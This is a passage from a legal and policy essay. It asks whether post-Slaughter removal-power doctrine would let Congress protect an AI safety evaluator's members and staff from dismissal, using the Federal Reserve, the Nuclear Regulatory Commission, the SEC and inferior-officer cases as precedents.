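The Supreme Court required a chance to respond but did not say that anyone neutral had to hear the response, so a committee of the President's own appointees may be enough. Cook's main safeguard is the court review that would follow a second dismissal, although Roberts described that review as deferential. She has also gained time, and still held her seat in mid-November 2026, almost 15 months after Trump announced her dismissal. Slaughter waited about as long for the ruling against her and was out of office for all but a few days of that time.

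### The First and Second Banks

The government had not challenged the governors' removal protection, but Thomas argued that it was unconstitutional, and Roberts answered him in about two pages. Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that the Court should settle the issue at once because, after *Slaughter*, people would wonder whether the President could dismiss several governors at will, and even temporary doubt could unsettle the economy. He also wrote that the ruling did not decide whether Trump could lawfully remove Cook for cause.

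Roberts's constitutional argument begins with the First Bank of the United States, which the First Congress chartered in 1791. The government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted private direction because he feared that officials would misuse the bank in an emergency, and that even a suspicion of this would damage its credit. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the President could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors. According to Roberts, both banks helped regulate the early financial system by acting as a check on state banks.

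The Federal Reserve is much more powerful than either bank, and the President appoints all its governors. Roberts thought a close match was unnecessary. He borrowed an approach from *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), a gun case in which the Court asked whether a modern law was consistent with the principles behind early laws. He found in the two banks the principle that monetary policy should be free of political interference.

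Roberts did not turn this into a general test, but the Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents in later cases. A defender of another protected body would probably have to show that early Congresses placed the same function outside full presidential control, and that the modern body follows the principle behind that choice.

### Whether the exception is principled

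Barrett had joined the majority in *Slaughter* and accepted its general rule, but she found *Cook* in serious tension with it. *Slaughter* required presidential control whenever an agency carries out a law against private parties, and the Board of Governors does that constantly. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also asked whether any Board powers unrelated to monetary policy kept their protection merely because they already existed, and whether other agencies could have a historical exception if the Federal Reserve could.

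Thomas pressed the historical objection, arguing that the early banks had no governmental power. They did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, and Hamilton had defended the First Bank partly because its rules concerned only its own property. The Board, by contrast, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, limit debit card fees and ban individuals from the industry. He traced the Board to Woodrow Wilson and to bankers who admired the German central bank.

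The best reply is that Roberts relied on the same kind of evidence in both cases. The Congress that debated the removal of department heads in 1789 chartered the First Bank less than two years later. If its understanding of the Constitution supports presidential control, its decision to keep a national bank outside that control should also count. The Federal Reserve also has unusual features the FTC lacks, including privately owned regional banks whose representatives help set policy.

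This reply works fairly well for monetary policy, because the Federal Reserve's lending and bond purchases resemble what the early banks did. It works badly for fines and industry bans, where Thomas's objection is hard to answer. An exception for monetary policy alone would have been easier to defend, but it might have required Congress to divide the Board. The majority was probably unwilling to risk that, and Kavanaugh was frank about the economic danger. Thomas answered that an argument about good economic policy cannot override the Constitution.

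Only Thomas would have struck down the governors' protection, but Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett did not endorse it. An advocate for a second historical exception would therefore be asking the Court to extend a rule that had five votes, three of them from justices who had wanted to keep *Humphrey's Executor*.

### Early inspectors and the example evaluator

Hamilton's reasoning applies well to an AI evaluator. A President may be tempted to let a dangerous model run because the economic benefits would come before the harm, much as he may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. If companies and foreign governments suspect that the White House influenced a test result, the result loses much of its value even if they are wrong.

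But Roberts also needed an early institution as precedent, and the First Congress created no national safety commission. The most useful precedent is probably its 1790 law on merchant seamen. If the first mate and most of the crew thought a ship bound for a foreign port was unfit for the voyage, they could make the master stop and apply to a judge or justice of the peace. Three people skilled in maritime affairs then examined the ship and reported, and the judge decided whether it could sail. The ship was a dangerous machine examined by experts outside the President's control, and their findings could stop its owner from using it.

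A later example is the steamboat law of 1838. After a series of boiler explosions, Congress told federal district judges to appoint skilled inspectors who had no financial interest in making steam engines or boilers. A steamboat needed the inspectors' certificate to get a license to carry passengers or goods.

The argument would probably still fail. The ship's examiners did a single job and held no continuing office, and a judge made the binding decision. Their example supports giving a safety dispute to a court, which nobody doubts Congress can do. The steamboat inspectors came almost fifty years after the founding, and their statute had no for-cause clause, so their independence came from the judges who appointed them. Their history points toward presidential control, because in 1852 Congress put supervising inspectors above the local ones and had the President appoint them with the Senate's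 consent.

A lawyer could describe the principle more broadly and say that the founding generation wanted expert judgments about danger to be free of politics. That version would cover much of what independent agencies do, including a good deal of the FTC's work, so the Court could not accept it without undoing *Slaughter*.

The exception does not justify removal protection for the example evaluator if it issues certificates that bind companies under power (b), orders halts under power (c), or brings enforcement suits under power (d). There is a better argument for protecting testing and publishing, power (a), which is that it may not be executive power at all. Congress also can't count on solving the problem by making the evaluator a division of the Federal Reserve, because Roberts wrote in footnote 6 that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the central bank new regulatory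 powers remote from monetary policy.

### A protected tribunal

*Slaughter* also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized non-Article III courts, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, from removal. These judges serve fixed terms, usually of 15 years, while ordinary federal judges serve for life under Article III of the Constitution. Under a statute that Thomas quotes in *Cook*, the President may remove a Tax Court judge only after an opportunity for a public hearing, on the same three grounds as an FTC commissioner, "but for no other cause." At the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, the judges of a federal appeals court decide whether to remove a judge.

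The legal status of Tax Court judges is unclear. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), the Supreme Court said that the Tax Court exercises judicial power. In *Kuretski v. Commissioner* (2014), the D.C. Circuit treated the court as part of the executive branch for purposes of removal. Congress responded in 2015 with a statute declaring the Tax Court independent of the executive branch, but Congress cannot settle the constitutional question by statute.

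Congress could use this category to split the example evaluator in two. An executive agency, led by someone the President could fire at will, would test models and bring a case when it thought one had crossed a danger threshold. A tribunal of judges with fixed terms and for-cause protection would hear the agency and the developer, then decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. If it had, the statute would forbid the developer to run the model.

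Workplace safety law already divides the work similarly. Since 1970, the Labor Secretary has enforced the rules while a separate three-member commission decides cases that employers contest. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Supreme Court compared the commission's role to a court's and held that the power to make policy belonged to the Secretary. *Slaughter* did not address the commission's removal protection, which is now in doubt. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Cathy Harris suggests the protection may not survive, because her board also mainly decided cases.

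An AI tribunal would have a better chance if Congress made it function as a court, with no investigators and no power to write safety rules or choose its own cases. Congress would need to define the threshold for acceptable danger fairly precisely, since judges who set it themselves would be making policy.

A developer would also argue that only an Article III judge can stop a company from using its own property. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud in its own hearings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The Court distinguished an earlier case upholding the workplace safety system, where Congress had created new duties unlike those in traditional lawsuits. An AI threshold looks more like a workplace safety rule than a ban on fraud, but the justices have been narrowing the range of disputes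 that Congress may keep out of ordinary courts.

Congress could avoid most of these doubts by giving the judges life tenure under Article III. It did this with the customs board whose members Taft investigated, making it a specialized court in 1926 and declaring it an Article III court in 1956. A President cannot fire such judges. But they would serve for life in a field where technical knowledge goes out of date quickly.

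With either kind of judge, the President could not dismiss the tribunal's members for finding a favored company's model too dangerous or for clearing a model whose maker he disliked. The developer would also get a hearing before someone who did not work for the agency accusing it.

The President would still decide whether to bring the case. He could tell the agency to leave a model alone, test it lightly or settle on easy terms, and he could fire its head for refusing. The judges would then never see the evidence. A law requiring the agency to file whenever a test score passed a fixed number would help only somewhat, because the agency would still run the test. The Supreme Court also held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts usually cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

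In the Tax Court, the taxpayer starts the case by contesting a government demand. An AI tribunal built on that model would let a developer challenge a halt order, which guards against a vindictive President. It would not guard against a lenient one, because a company with permission to release its model has no reason to sue.

Congress could require every developer above a certain size to obtain the tribunal's approval before releasing a model. The developer would then have to bring the case, and the President could not allow a release by doing nothing. But the judges would be issuing licenses, which is ordinary work for an executive agency, so the argument that the tribunal is a court would be much weaker.

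## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: a regulator that can shut plants down

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 to regulate civilian reactors. It decides whether companies may build and run these dangerous machines, and it can order a working plant to shut down within days. It is probably the closest federal counterpart to the example evaluator, because it combines that power with a technical staff and five members who have the same for-cause removal protection as FTC commissioners. Since 2025 its members have worked under a President who wants many more reactors and thinks the commission has held them back.

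### From permit to shutdown order

Nobody may run a commercial reactor without the commission's permission. Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied on March 31, 2025, to build a four-reactor plant in Texas. The NRC's project timeline shows that staff accepted the application for review on May 12. They studied the plant's safety and environmental effects, and a licensing board scheduled a February 2026 session on objections to the project, according to Nuclear News' *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow's Long Mott application* (2026). The commission issued the permit on November 9, 2026. August's *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (2026) reported that Long Mott still needs a separate license to operate the plant.

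Once a plant is running, the commission can change, suspend or revoke its license by order. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* requires the order to describe the violations or hazardous conditions behind it. The company normally has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. If public safety requires it, or if the violation was willful, the commission can make the order effective immediately.

A company can challenge an order's immediate effect without waiting for the full hearing. It must offer evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error, and the staff must then persuade the presiding officer that they have "adequate evidence." The presiding officer can't suspend the order while considering the challenge. Even if the company wins, the order stays in force until the commissioners have looked at the ruling.

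An AI statute could copy this procedure for power (c), the halt order. A developer would get a quick hearing, but it could not keep a dangerous model running by filing a lawsuit. The drawback is that the commissioners make the agency's final decision on an order from their own staff. The company therefore depends heavily on their fairness, which is harder to trust if they can lose their jobs for displeasing the President.

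### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 24, 1987, the commission's regional office received a report that control room operators at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping on duty. A week later, the commission ordered a shutdown and gave the owner, Philadelphia Electric, 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 was already down for refueling. According to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), operators had slept or neglected their duties from time to time for at least five months, particularly on the overnight shift. Their managers knew or should have known, and none of the listed findings concerned faulty equipment.

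In May 1987 the company's lawyer also told the commission's regional counsel about an allegation that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector in the control room. Gutierrez (1987) recorded in *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* that the story had already passed through several people.

Thomas Murley, head of the commission's reactor office, explained the shutdown to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988. The plant had a long record of violations, including one that led to a $200,000 penalty in 1986. In 1985 an inspector had seen an operator at the Unit 3 controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. Murley said that, given this history, the commission could not find "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and it treated continued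 operation as an immediate threat to the public.

Under this standard, Philadelphia Electric had to show that it could operate safely, without the commission having to prove that an accident was likely. Doing so took the company two years. The commission's staff found fault with the company's first restart plan, partly because it did not acknowledge that senior management had failed to recognize the problems. The company then reorganized, replaced the plant's operations managers and retrained the operators.

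The commissioners finally voted 3–0 to let the plant restart. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, a fourth commissioner was abroad and the fifth abstained because he had once served on the company's board. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the commission's history.

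The "reasonable assurance" standard would be harder to apply to an AI developer. By 1987 the commission had years of experience with control rooms and knew what a well-run one looked like. An AI evaluator has much less experience judging when a developer has done enough to restart a model, so a halt could last indefinitely or end on weak evidence.

Peach Bottom is also a poor test of political independence. A President had little reason to fight for one badly managed plant, whereas a halt order against the country's leading AI company would affect national policy.

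### The administration's case against the commission

President Trump criticized the commission in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978, he wrote, the United States authorized 133 reactors that were later completed. The commission had authorized only a fraction of that number since, and only two of those had entered commercial operation. It charged applicants by the hour, so slow reviews brought in more money. Trump argued that it had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without considering the drawbacks of doing without nuclear power, including pollution from other fuels.

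The order set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply power for AI. Trump could also cite Congress, which had told the commission in 2024 to regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

His reactor figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they show how many reactors the commission authorized but not how many reactors companies wanted to build. The broader complaint is reasonable. The public will blame a safety regulator for an accident but rarely notices the benefits lost when it refuses or delays a permit, so its officials have a reason to be too cautious. Officials deciding whether to release an AI model would have the same incentive.

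The order gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. A cap on hourly fees limits what the commission can charge if a review takes too long. Long Mott received its permit a little over 19 months after it applied, and three days short of 18 months after the staff accepted its application. The NRC (2026) counted it as the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year.

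A faster decision can still be careful. Staff finished the Long Mott safety review a month early, which the commission credited to a core team of technical experts and close work with the applicant. The review's length alone doesn't show how good it was. But a fixed deadline is riskier when the work is unpredictable, and the order allows extra time only when the applicant is at fault. An AI evaluator that discovered an unexpected ability on the last day of testing would need time to investigate, even if the developer had cooperated fully.

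### Hanson's dismissal and the commission's membership

The commission's statute, in the *Public Health and Welfare* title of the U.S. Code, lists the same three grounds for removal as the FTC's. No more than three members may belong to one party, and the commission needs three members present to do business. The President chooses the chair, who runs the staff and spending, and can take away that position at any time.

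Members serve five-year terms, and one term ends each June, so a President can appoint a majority by his third summer in office without firing anyone.

On June 13, 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. The White House emailed Hanson that his position was "terminated effective immediately." Trump had appointed him in 2020, NOTUS reported, and President Biden had made him chair the following year. He was the first commissioner a President had fired since the agency opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

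The email gave no cause. A White House spokeswoman told reporters that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (NPR, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). That reason is a disagreement over policy, which the three statutory grounds do not cover.

Some of the criticism came from people who wanted more reactors. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional organization, warned that firing commissioners without cause created uncertainty that could delay new plants. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, told Utility Dive that a full commission was nearly twice as efficient as one with three members, based on the institute's analysis of the commission's voting records. This compares commissions by size, not independence, but it suggests that a President who wants an agency to move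 faster can slow it down by firing commissioners.

Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned in July. At one point in 2025 the commission had only two members, both Democrats, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). If Hanson had stayed, it would have had the three members it needed for a quorum.

By December 22 the Senate had confirmed enough new members to fill all five seats, with three Republicans and two Democrats (Nuclear News, *The NRC is back to five commissioners*, 2026). In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh, one of the new Republicans, chairman in place of David Wright, who remained a commissioner. Douglas Weaver, the other new Republican, started a full term in June that runs until 2031 (NRC, 2026).

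The Court decided *Slaughter* later that month. It ruled only on the FTC's removal clause, so the nuclear commission's clause is still in the statute. Ari Peskoe, a Harvard energy lawyer, made the same point about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets and gas pipelines. He said it remained to be seen whether a President would fire one of its members and whether that member would sue (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

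A nuclear commissioner who sued over being fired would almost certainly lose. The commission makes binding rules, licenses private companies and can shut down their plants, all of which fit Chief Justice Roberts's description of executing a law against private parties. But Trump already had a Republican majority on the commission and a chairman of his choice, so he had less reason to fire anyone.

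### Changing the rules and changing a finding

Besides setting deadlines, Trump's executive order called for staff cuts and told the commission to rewrite its regulations with help from the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project. By September 2026 the rewrite involved 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

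Most of these changes concern policy, speed or administration. A President may reasonably want shorter hearings, and the public can blame him if the results are bad.

Radiation limits are harder to classify because they involve both a political question about how much risk workers should bear and a scientific question about whether small doses cause harm. The commission's rules have relied on a model in which any dose of radiation does some harm, in proportion to its size, so they require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable." In the order, Trump wrote that the model lacked a sound scientific basis and told the commission to reconsider it. In July 2026 the commission proposed to drop the requirement and use fixed dose thresholds. Trump had announced his answer to the scientific question before the commission did its review. The commission may have agreed with him on the evidence,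 but outsiders can't easily tell so soon after Hanson's dismissal.

The order also affected the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress created to advise the commission on reactor hazards and that acts as an outside check on the commission's staff. Trump told the commission to reduce the committee to its legal minimum and focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy." In November 2026 the commission announced a rule that uses the same phrase, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. The rule may well save experts from repeating routine work, but they will have fewer chances to notice a problem in a design that everyone else considers familiar.

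Trump also moved some decisions away from the commission. A companion order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy*, put test reactors under the Energy Department, whose head he can fire at will. The main order directed the commission to create a fast route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested and shown to work safely. For those designs, the commission is to examine only the risks that arise from the new use. The department's judgment would in effect replace the commission's on risks the department has already addressed.

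None of these documents records an instruction to reach a particular conclusion about a particular reactor. Evidence of such an instruction, if it exists, would probably be in the staff's internal objections. Murray and Kaptur asked for every formal dissent on the changes, along with management's replies. They were in the minority when they wrote, but their party won control of Congress in November 2026 and will soon be able to press the request harder.

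A President could influence an AI evaluator in the same public ways, without contacting its members about a specific model. He could direct it to raise the danger threshold, finish each test within 30 days, or accept the Defense Department's results for any model the armed forces had already tried. Removal protection would make it easier for the members to refuse, but it would not help them if Congress had given another department the power to test models.

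### Whether removal clauses change behavior

We cannot tell from the nuclear commission's recent history how much its removal clause mattered, because the executive order, Hanson's dismissal, the vacancies and the new appointments came within about seven months of one another. Any of these, or the growing number of companies that want to build plants, could explain why the commission now works faster.

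Studies of other agencies suggest that appointments strongly affect what an agency does. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked the output of seven federal agencies, including the FTC, during the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. All seven responded to political pressure, and new appointments had more effect than budgets, legislation or reorganizations. Wood and Waterman did not isolate the effect of removal clauses, but their results make it hard to argue that such a clause keeps an agency's work the same from one President to the next.

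More audit board members left early after they lost their removal protection. This is more direct evidence, but it doesn't show that the board's decisions changed.

A case from the electricity industry is probably more relevant to a halt order. In Trump's first term, his administration asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to favor coal plants. All five members voted against the proposal in January 2018, although Trump had appointed four of them. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues that she strongly doubted this would happen again after *Slaughter*. This is her opinion, and nobody knows how the members would have voted without removal protection. Still, party loyalty can't explain why Trump's own appointees voted against him.

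These findings are compatible. A new President's appointees can change an agency's routine work even if no one fears dismissal, while the clause matters in the occasional case where the members refuse something the President badly wants. Such cases would barely affect the average output that a study measures. An AI evaluator's order to halt a major company's model would be one of these cases.

How well the protection works also depends on the appointee. The Congressional Research Service notes that an appointee may follow the President's preferences for political or policy reasons, whatever the statute provides. Someone who agrees with the President or hopes for a better government job can do so without any threat of removal.

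### The Securities and Exchange Commission and the limits of custom

Custom might protect an evaluator with halt power if law no longer can. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the best test of this, because its members had no removal clause and could rely only on custom. Congress created the SEC in 1934, when *Myers* was the leading case and a year before *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the members of most regulatory commissions had either explicit protection or an implicit understanding that a President needed cause to remove them.

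For about ninety years, then, custom protected SEC members from removal about as well as a statutory clause protected FTC members. That protection did not keep policy stable. Under President Biden, the SEC required companies to disclose climate risks, and in May 2026 it proposed ending the requirement.

Presidents have also benefited from a custom that the chair of a commission usually resigns when the other party takes the White House, even with years left in the term. Roberts noted in *Slaughter* that Lina Khan, the FTC's former chair, had followed this practice a few weeks after Trump took office. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, left on inauguration day.

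In 2025 Trump broke the understanding that a President does not fire commissioners over policy. Two of the people he dismissed, Todd Harper and Tanya Otsuka, served on the credit union regulator's board, which is not among the 16 bodies that the Congressional Research Service lists as having removal clauses. He also dismissed Hanson and Slaughter despite written clauses, though such clauses gave officials a clearer case in court. A member of a body without one must first persuade a judge that Congress meant to provide protection it never mentioned, as the war claims commissioner did in *Wiener*.

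The SEC became all-Republican without Trump having to fire anyone. Its last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, left in January 2026 after her term had expired, leaving three Republicans. Neither a removal clause nor a custom against firing requires a President to fill an empty seat.

Research on central banks also suggests that practice can matter more than legal text, so a law against dismissal may do little where governments ignore it. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries using an index of legal independence that included, among many other features, the rules on dismissing the bank's governor. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the actual turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation.

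Congress cannot enact a custom that protects an AI evaluator's members from removal. Presidents create such a custom by keeping officials they would rather fire, and each President can see whether the last one did. Presidents had shown the SEC this restraint for decades before 2025. A new evaluator would have no such history, and its first halt order might be the first time a President had a strong reason to fire its members.

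## Comans and Perkins: protection for officials below the agency head

After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly can't give for-cause removal protection to the head of an agency that orders companies to stop an activity. But most federal officers work under an agency head, and since 1886 the Supreme Court has let Congress limit the dismissal of at least some of them. Congress could therefore try to protect an AI evaluator's chief by having a Cabinet secretary appoint and supervise her, which would make her an inferior officer.

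### The cadet engineer

The Navy discharged a cadet engineer named Perkins to cut costs. By statute, it could dismiss him only if he had failed an examination or a court-martial had found misconduct, and neither had happened. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *United States v. Perkins* (1886). It held that when Congress lets a department head appoint inferior officers, Congress "may limit and restrict the power of removal as it deems best" (quoted in Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). The Court reasoned that because the Appointments Clause allows Congress to choose who appoints such officers, it also allows Congress to regulate their removal.

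*Perkins* left open whether Congress could also limit the removal of inferior officers whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Chief Justice Taft wrote in *Myers* that Congress could do so only if it gave their appointment to someone else. Frank Myers, a postmaster, was an inferior officer, but the President had appointed him with the Senate's consent, so the rule in *Perkins* did not help him. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might respond to *Slaughter* by requiring Senate approval for more inferior officers. For an AI evaluator this could backfire, because a director confirmed by the Senate would have a weaker claim to protection than one appointed by a secretary alone.

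In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice Roberts described the exception much more narrowly, as covering inferior officers with "limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority." That description fits the prosecutor in *Morrison*, but it does not appear in *Perkins*, and Baker and colleagues call it a single conclusory line. The official in *Seila Law* headed an agency, so Roberts did not need to decide how far Congress could protect anyone lower down. An evaluation director with a large staff and a budget would easily meet the test in *Perkins* (1886), but she would probably fail the one in *Seila Law* (2020) because she has administrative authority.

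### The dismissal of Mary Comans

Mary Comans joined the government in 2004 and became chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2017. She belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service. An agency may remove career members of the Service for misconduct, neglect of duty, malfeasance or refusing a reassignment. The government fired her in February 2025, formally citing only the President's power under Article II. At the same time, officials publicly accused her of going around her superiors to make "egregious payments for luxury NYC hotels for migrants." She sued, arguing that the government had taken her job and damaged her reputation without due process.

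Judge Michael Nachmanoff of the federal district court in Alexandria, Virginia, issued his opinion in *Comans v. Executive Office of the President* (available on Justia) on July 21, 2026, three weeks after *Slaughter*. Relying on the wording in *Seila Law*, the government argued that Comans was an inferior officer whose duties were too important for Congress to protect her from removal. It did not claim that the President could fire every civil servant at will. It also argued that the principles in *Slaughter* were not limited to agency heads, and that the Court had left open possible exceptions only for officials without executive power and for functions that the government had traditionally handled outside the executive branch.

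Nachmanoff ruled for Comans. He applied the *Morrison* test, asking whether the restriction on removing her would impede the President's ability to do his constitutional duty, and answered with "a clear 'no.'" He found that her duties were not central enough, and the civil service rules not strict enough, to deprive the executive branch of meaningful control over her. He noted that in *Free Enterprise Fund* the Supreme Court had dismissed the idea that the Senior Executive Service's protections were unconstitutional. He wrote that *Slaughter* "had nothing to say about inferior officers" and that a trial judge should be very cautious about extending it to them.

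Nachmanoff did not have to decide whether *Perkins* was compatible with the majority's view in *Slaughter* that officers only use the President's power, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedent. That view applies as readily to a subordinate as to a commissioner, so his ruling is a limited guide to later decisions.

Baker and colleagues reply more directly that an inferior officer has a superior who can override her decisions, and the President can fire that superior. He therefore controls how the government uses its power even if he cannot fire the person who made the first decision. They add that Justice Joseph Story, whose 1833 treatise Roberts relied on in *Slaughter*, thought Congress could regulate the removal of inferior officers. So did Justice Scalia, even in his *Morrison* dissent. Two of the three writers have filed a brief supporting dismissed officials in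 another case, but the history they cite is hard to dispute.

However, the argument from overriding is weaker when an official fails to do the work, because a superior cannot easily reverse inaction. If an evaluation director kept putting off a test, the Commerce Secretary would have no finding to overrule and would have to prove neglect of duty to remove the director.

Nachmanoff declared that the government had violated Comans's rights and ordered a hearing where she could clear her name. Law & Crime reported that she did not immediately get her job or salary back.

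He also doubted that she was an officer. She supervised about 450 people and managed a budget of roughly $45 billion, but much of her work was internal. She did not make rules, judge disputes or enforce the law against private parties. Baker and colleagues think she probably was an officer, because FEMA's regulations let her approve certain disaster-relief costs, but they call the question close. Her status did not affect the result, since *Perkins* would protect her either way, but the doubt about it makes *Comans* a weaker precedent for an evaluation director, whose findings could shut down a company's product.

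### Later rulings

On October 26, 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan protected Maurene Comey, whose duties were much more clearly executive. Comey had been a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years when the Justice Department fired her by email in July 2025, citing Article II. Her father is James Comey, a former FBI director whom Trump has long opposed. The government argued that Congress could not restrict the removal of prosecutors at all, because they use powers that belong to the President alone.

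Judge Jesse Furman rejected this in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026). A statute lets the Attorney General remove an assistant prosecutor, but he held that she must also follow the Civil Service Reform Act, the 1978 law that protects most career staff. The Act requires notice, a chance to respond, and a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service." Furman inferred that Comey had taken another job on December 20, 2025, and awarded her back pay and retroactive reinstatement until then. If Congress can protect people who decide whom to prosecute, it should be able to protect someone who tests AI models and passes her findings to a superior. But the Justice Department intends to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

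The D.C. Circuit went further two weeks later, in a case about Voice of America, the government's international news broadcaster. In 2020 the head of its parent agency had fired the leaders of several broadcasters, and members of both parties objected. Congress responded by requiring a separate board to approve the dismissal of any network head. In January 2025 Trump fired six of the board's seven Senate-confirmed members. That summer, the parent agency told Michael Abramowitz, who ran Voice of America, to take a management job in Greenville, North Carolina, and removed him when he refused.

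Pillard explained in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (2026) that all three judges on the panel upheld an injunction protecting Abramowitz. She reasoned that the President controls the director indirectly, because the President controls the board and the board controls the director.

In *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (Reason, 2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler objected that this control does not exist in practice. A board with one member has no quorum, so nobody can now remove Abramowitz, and the Senate could prolong the situation by refusing to confirm new members. Adler expects the administration to seek further review, ultimately in the Supreme Court. His objection is good, but Trump caused the problem by removing board members, and he can nominate replacements.

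Congress could copy this arrangement for an AI evaluator, so that a President who wanted to dismiss the director would need a working board and a majority of its votes. But this is riskier than letting the Commerce Secretary remove her for cause. Voice of America reports the news and doesn't regulate anyone, and the justices may be less willing to accept a director whom no one can remove if her findings can stop a company's business.

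The main ruling on the other side comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board, Cathy Harris's former agency. In a case brought by two immigration judges, Jackler and Jaroch, the board decided that they were inferior officers whom the President could remove at will. *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026) argues that the board's test would leave no inferior officer with any protection and would take it from most ordinary employees. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reports that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed to hear the case with all its active judges.

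Ricketts (2026), in *Quick Take*, expected the argument before the end of 2026. She writes for a group that defends career staff and worries that another case, *Rogoff v. Trump*, could reach the Supreme Court first and produce a worse result for the civil service.

### Where a dismissed official can sue

Under the Civil Service Reform Act, a dismissed employee normally appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board and can go to court only afterward. Congress designed that system for an independent board, but after Harris lost her case, the President could fire the board's members at will. According to Baker and colleagues, the board has since stopped describing itself as independent. Its two remaining members have also ruled that they have no jurisdiction over the firing of anyone an agency can characterize as an inferior officer.

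Comans avoided the board by arguing that the Act sends it only cases about removals "taken under" the Act's own provisions, while the government had relied on the Constitution to remove her. Furman had already accepted this reasoning in April 2026, writing that Congress had not considered "Article II removals" of career staff because "they were not a thing." The government first told the board that it had no jurisdiction over Comans's case, then told Nachmanoff that Comans should have stayed before the board. In December 2026 another judge let an immigration judge challenge an Article II firing, as Wagner reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026).

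A President can easily close this route by citing misconduct under the Act as the reason in the dismissal letter, even on weak evidence. The official's case then goes to a board whose members the President can fire.

A second argument is that the board no longer works as Congress intended, so employees should not have to use it. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, was open to this argument in 2025. On May 26, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that court's decision because neither side had raised the point. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, added that the argument was also wrong, since firing the board's members had not changed the statute. Their point about the text is strong, but a fired official must still ask the board for her job back, and the President can fire board members for reinstating her.

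Congress could avoid the problem by writing a separate removal rule for the evaluation director. Pillard let Abramowitz go straight to court because she saw the Voice of America statute as a safeguard for journalism rather than an ordinary employment law. A court might read an AI statute the same way, but an explicit right to sue in district court and seek reinstatement would be safer. The statute should also forbid reassigning the director without her consent. Otherwise the Secretary could order her to take a job in another city, as the agency did with Abramowitz, and treat her refusal as grounds for removal.

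### The testing staff and Schedule Policy/Career

A protected director can do little if her staff are afraid to help her. Most testers are probably employees, not officers, and the President's constitutional claim to fire at will is weakest for employees. But he may not need a constitutional argument, because the Civil Service Reform Act's protections against dismissal do not cover posts that the executive branch classifies as policy-making or policy-advocating. Presidents long used this exception mainly for political appointees. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump revived a plan from his first term to apply the exception to career staff, in a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. People in these posts keep their jobs when the administration changes, but they lose the right to contest a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board.

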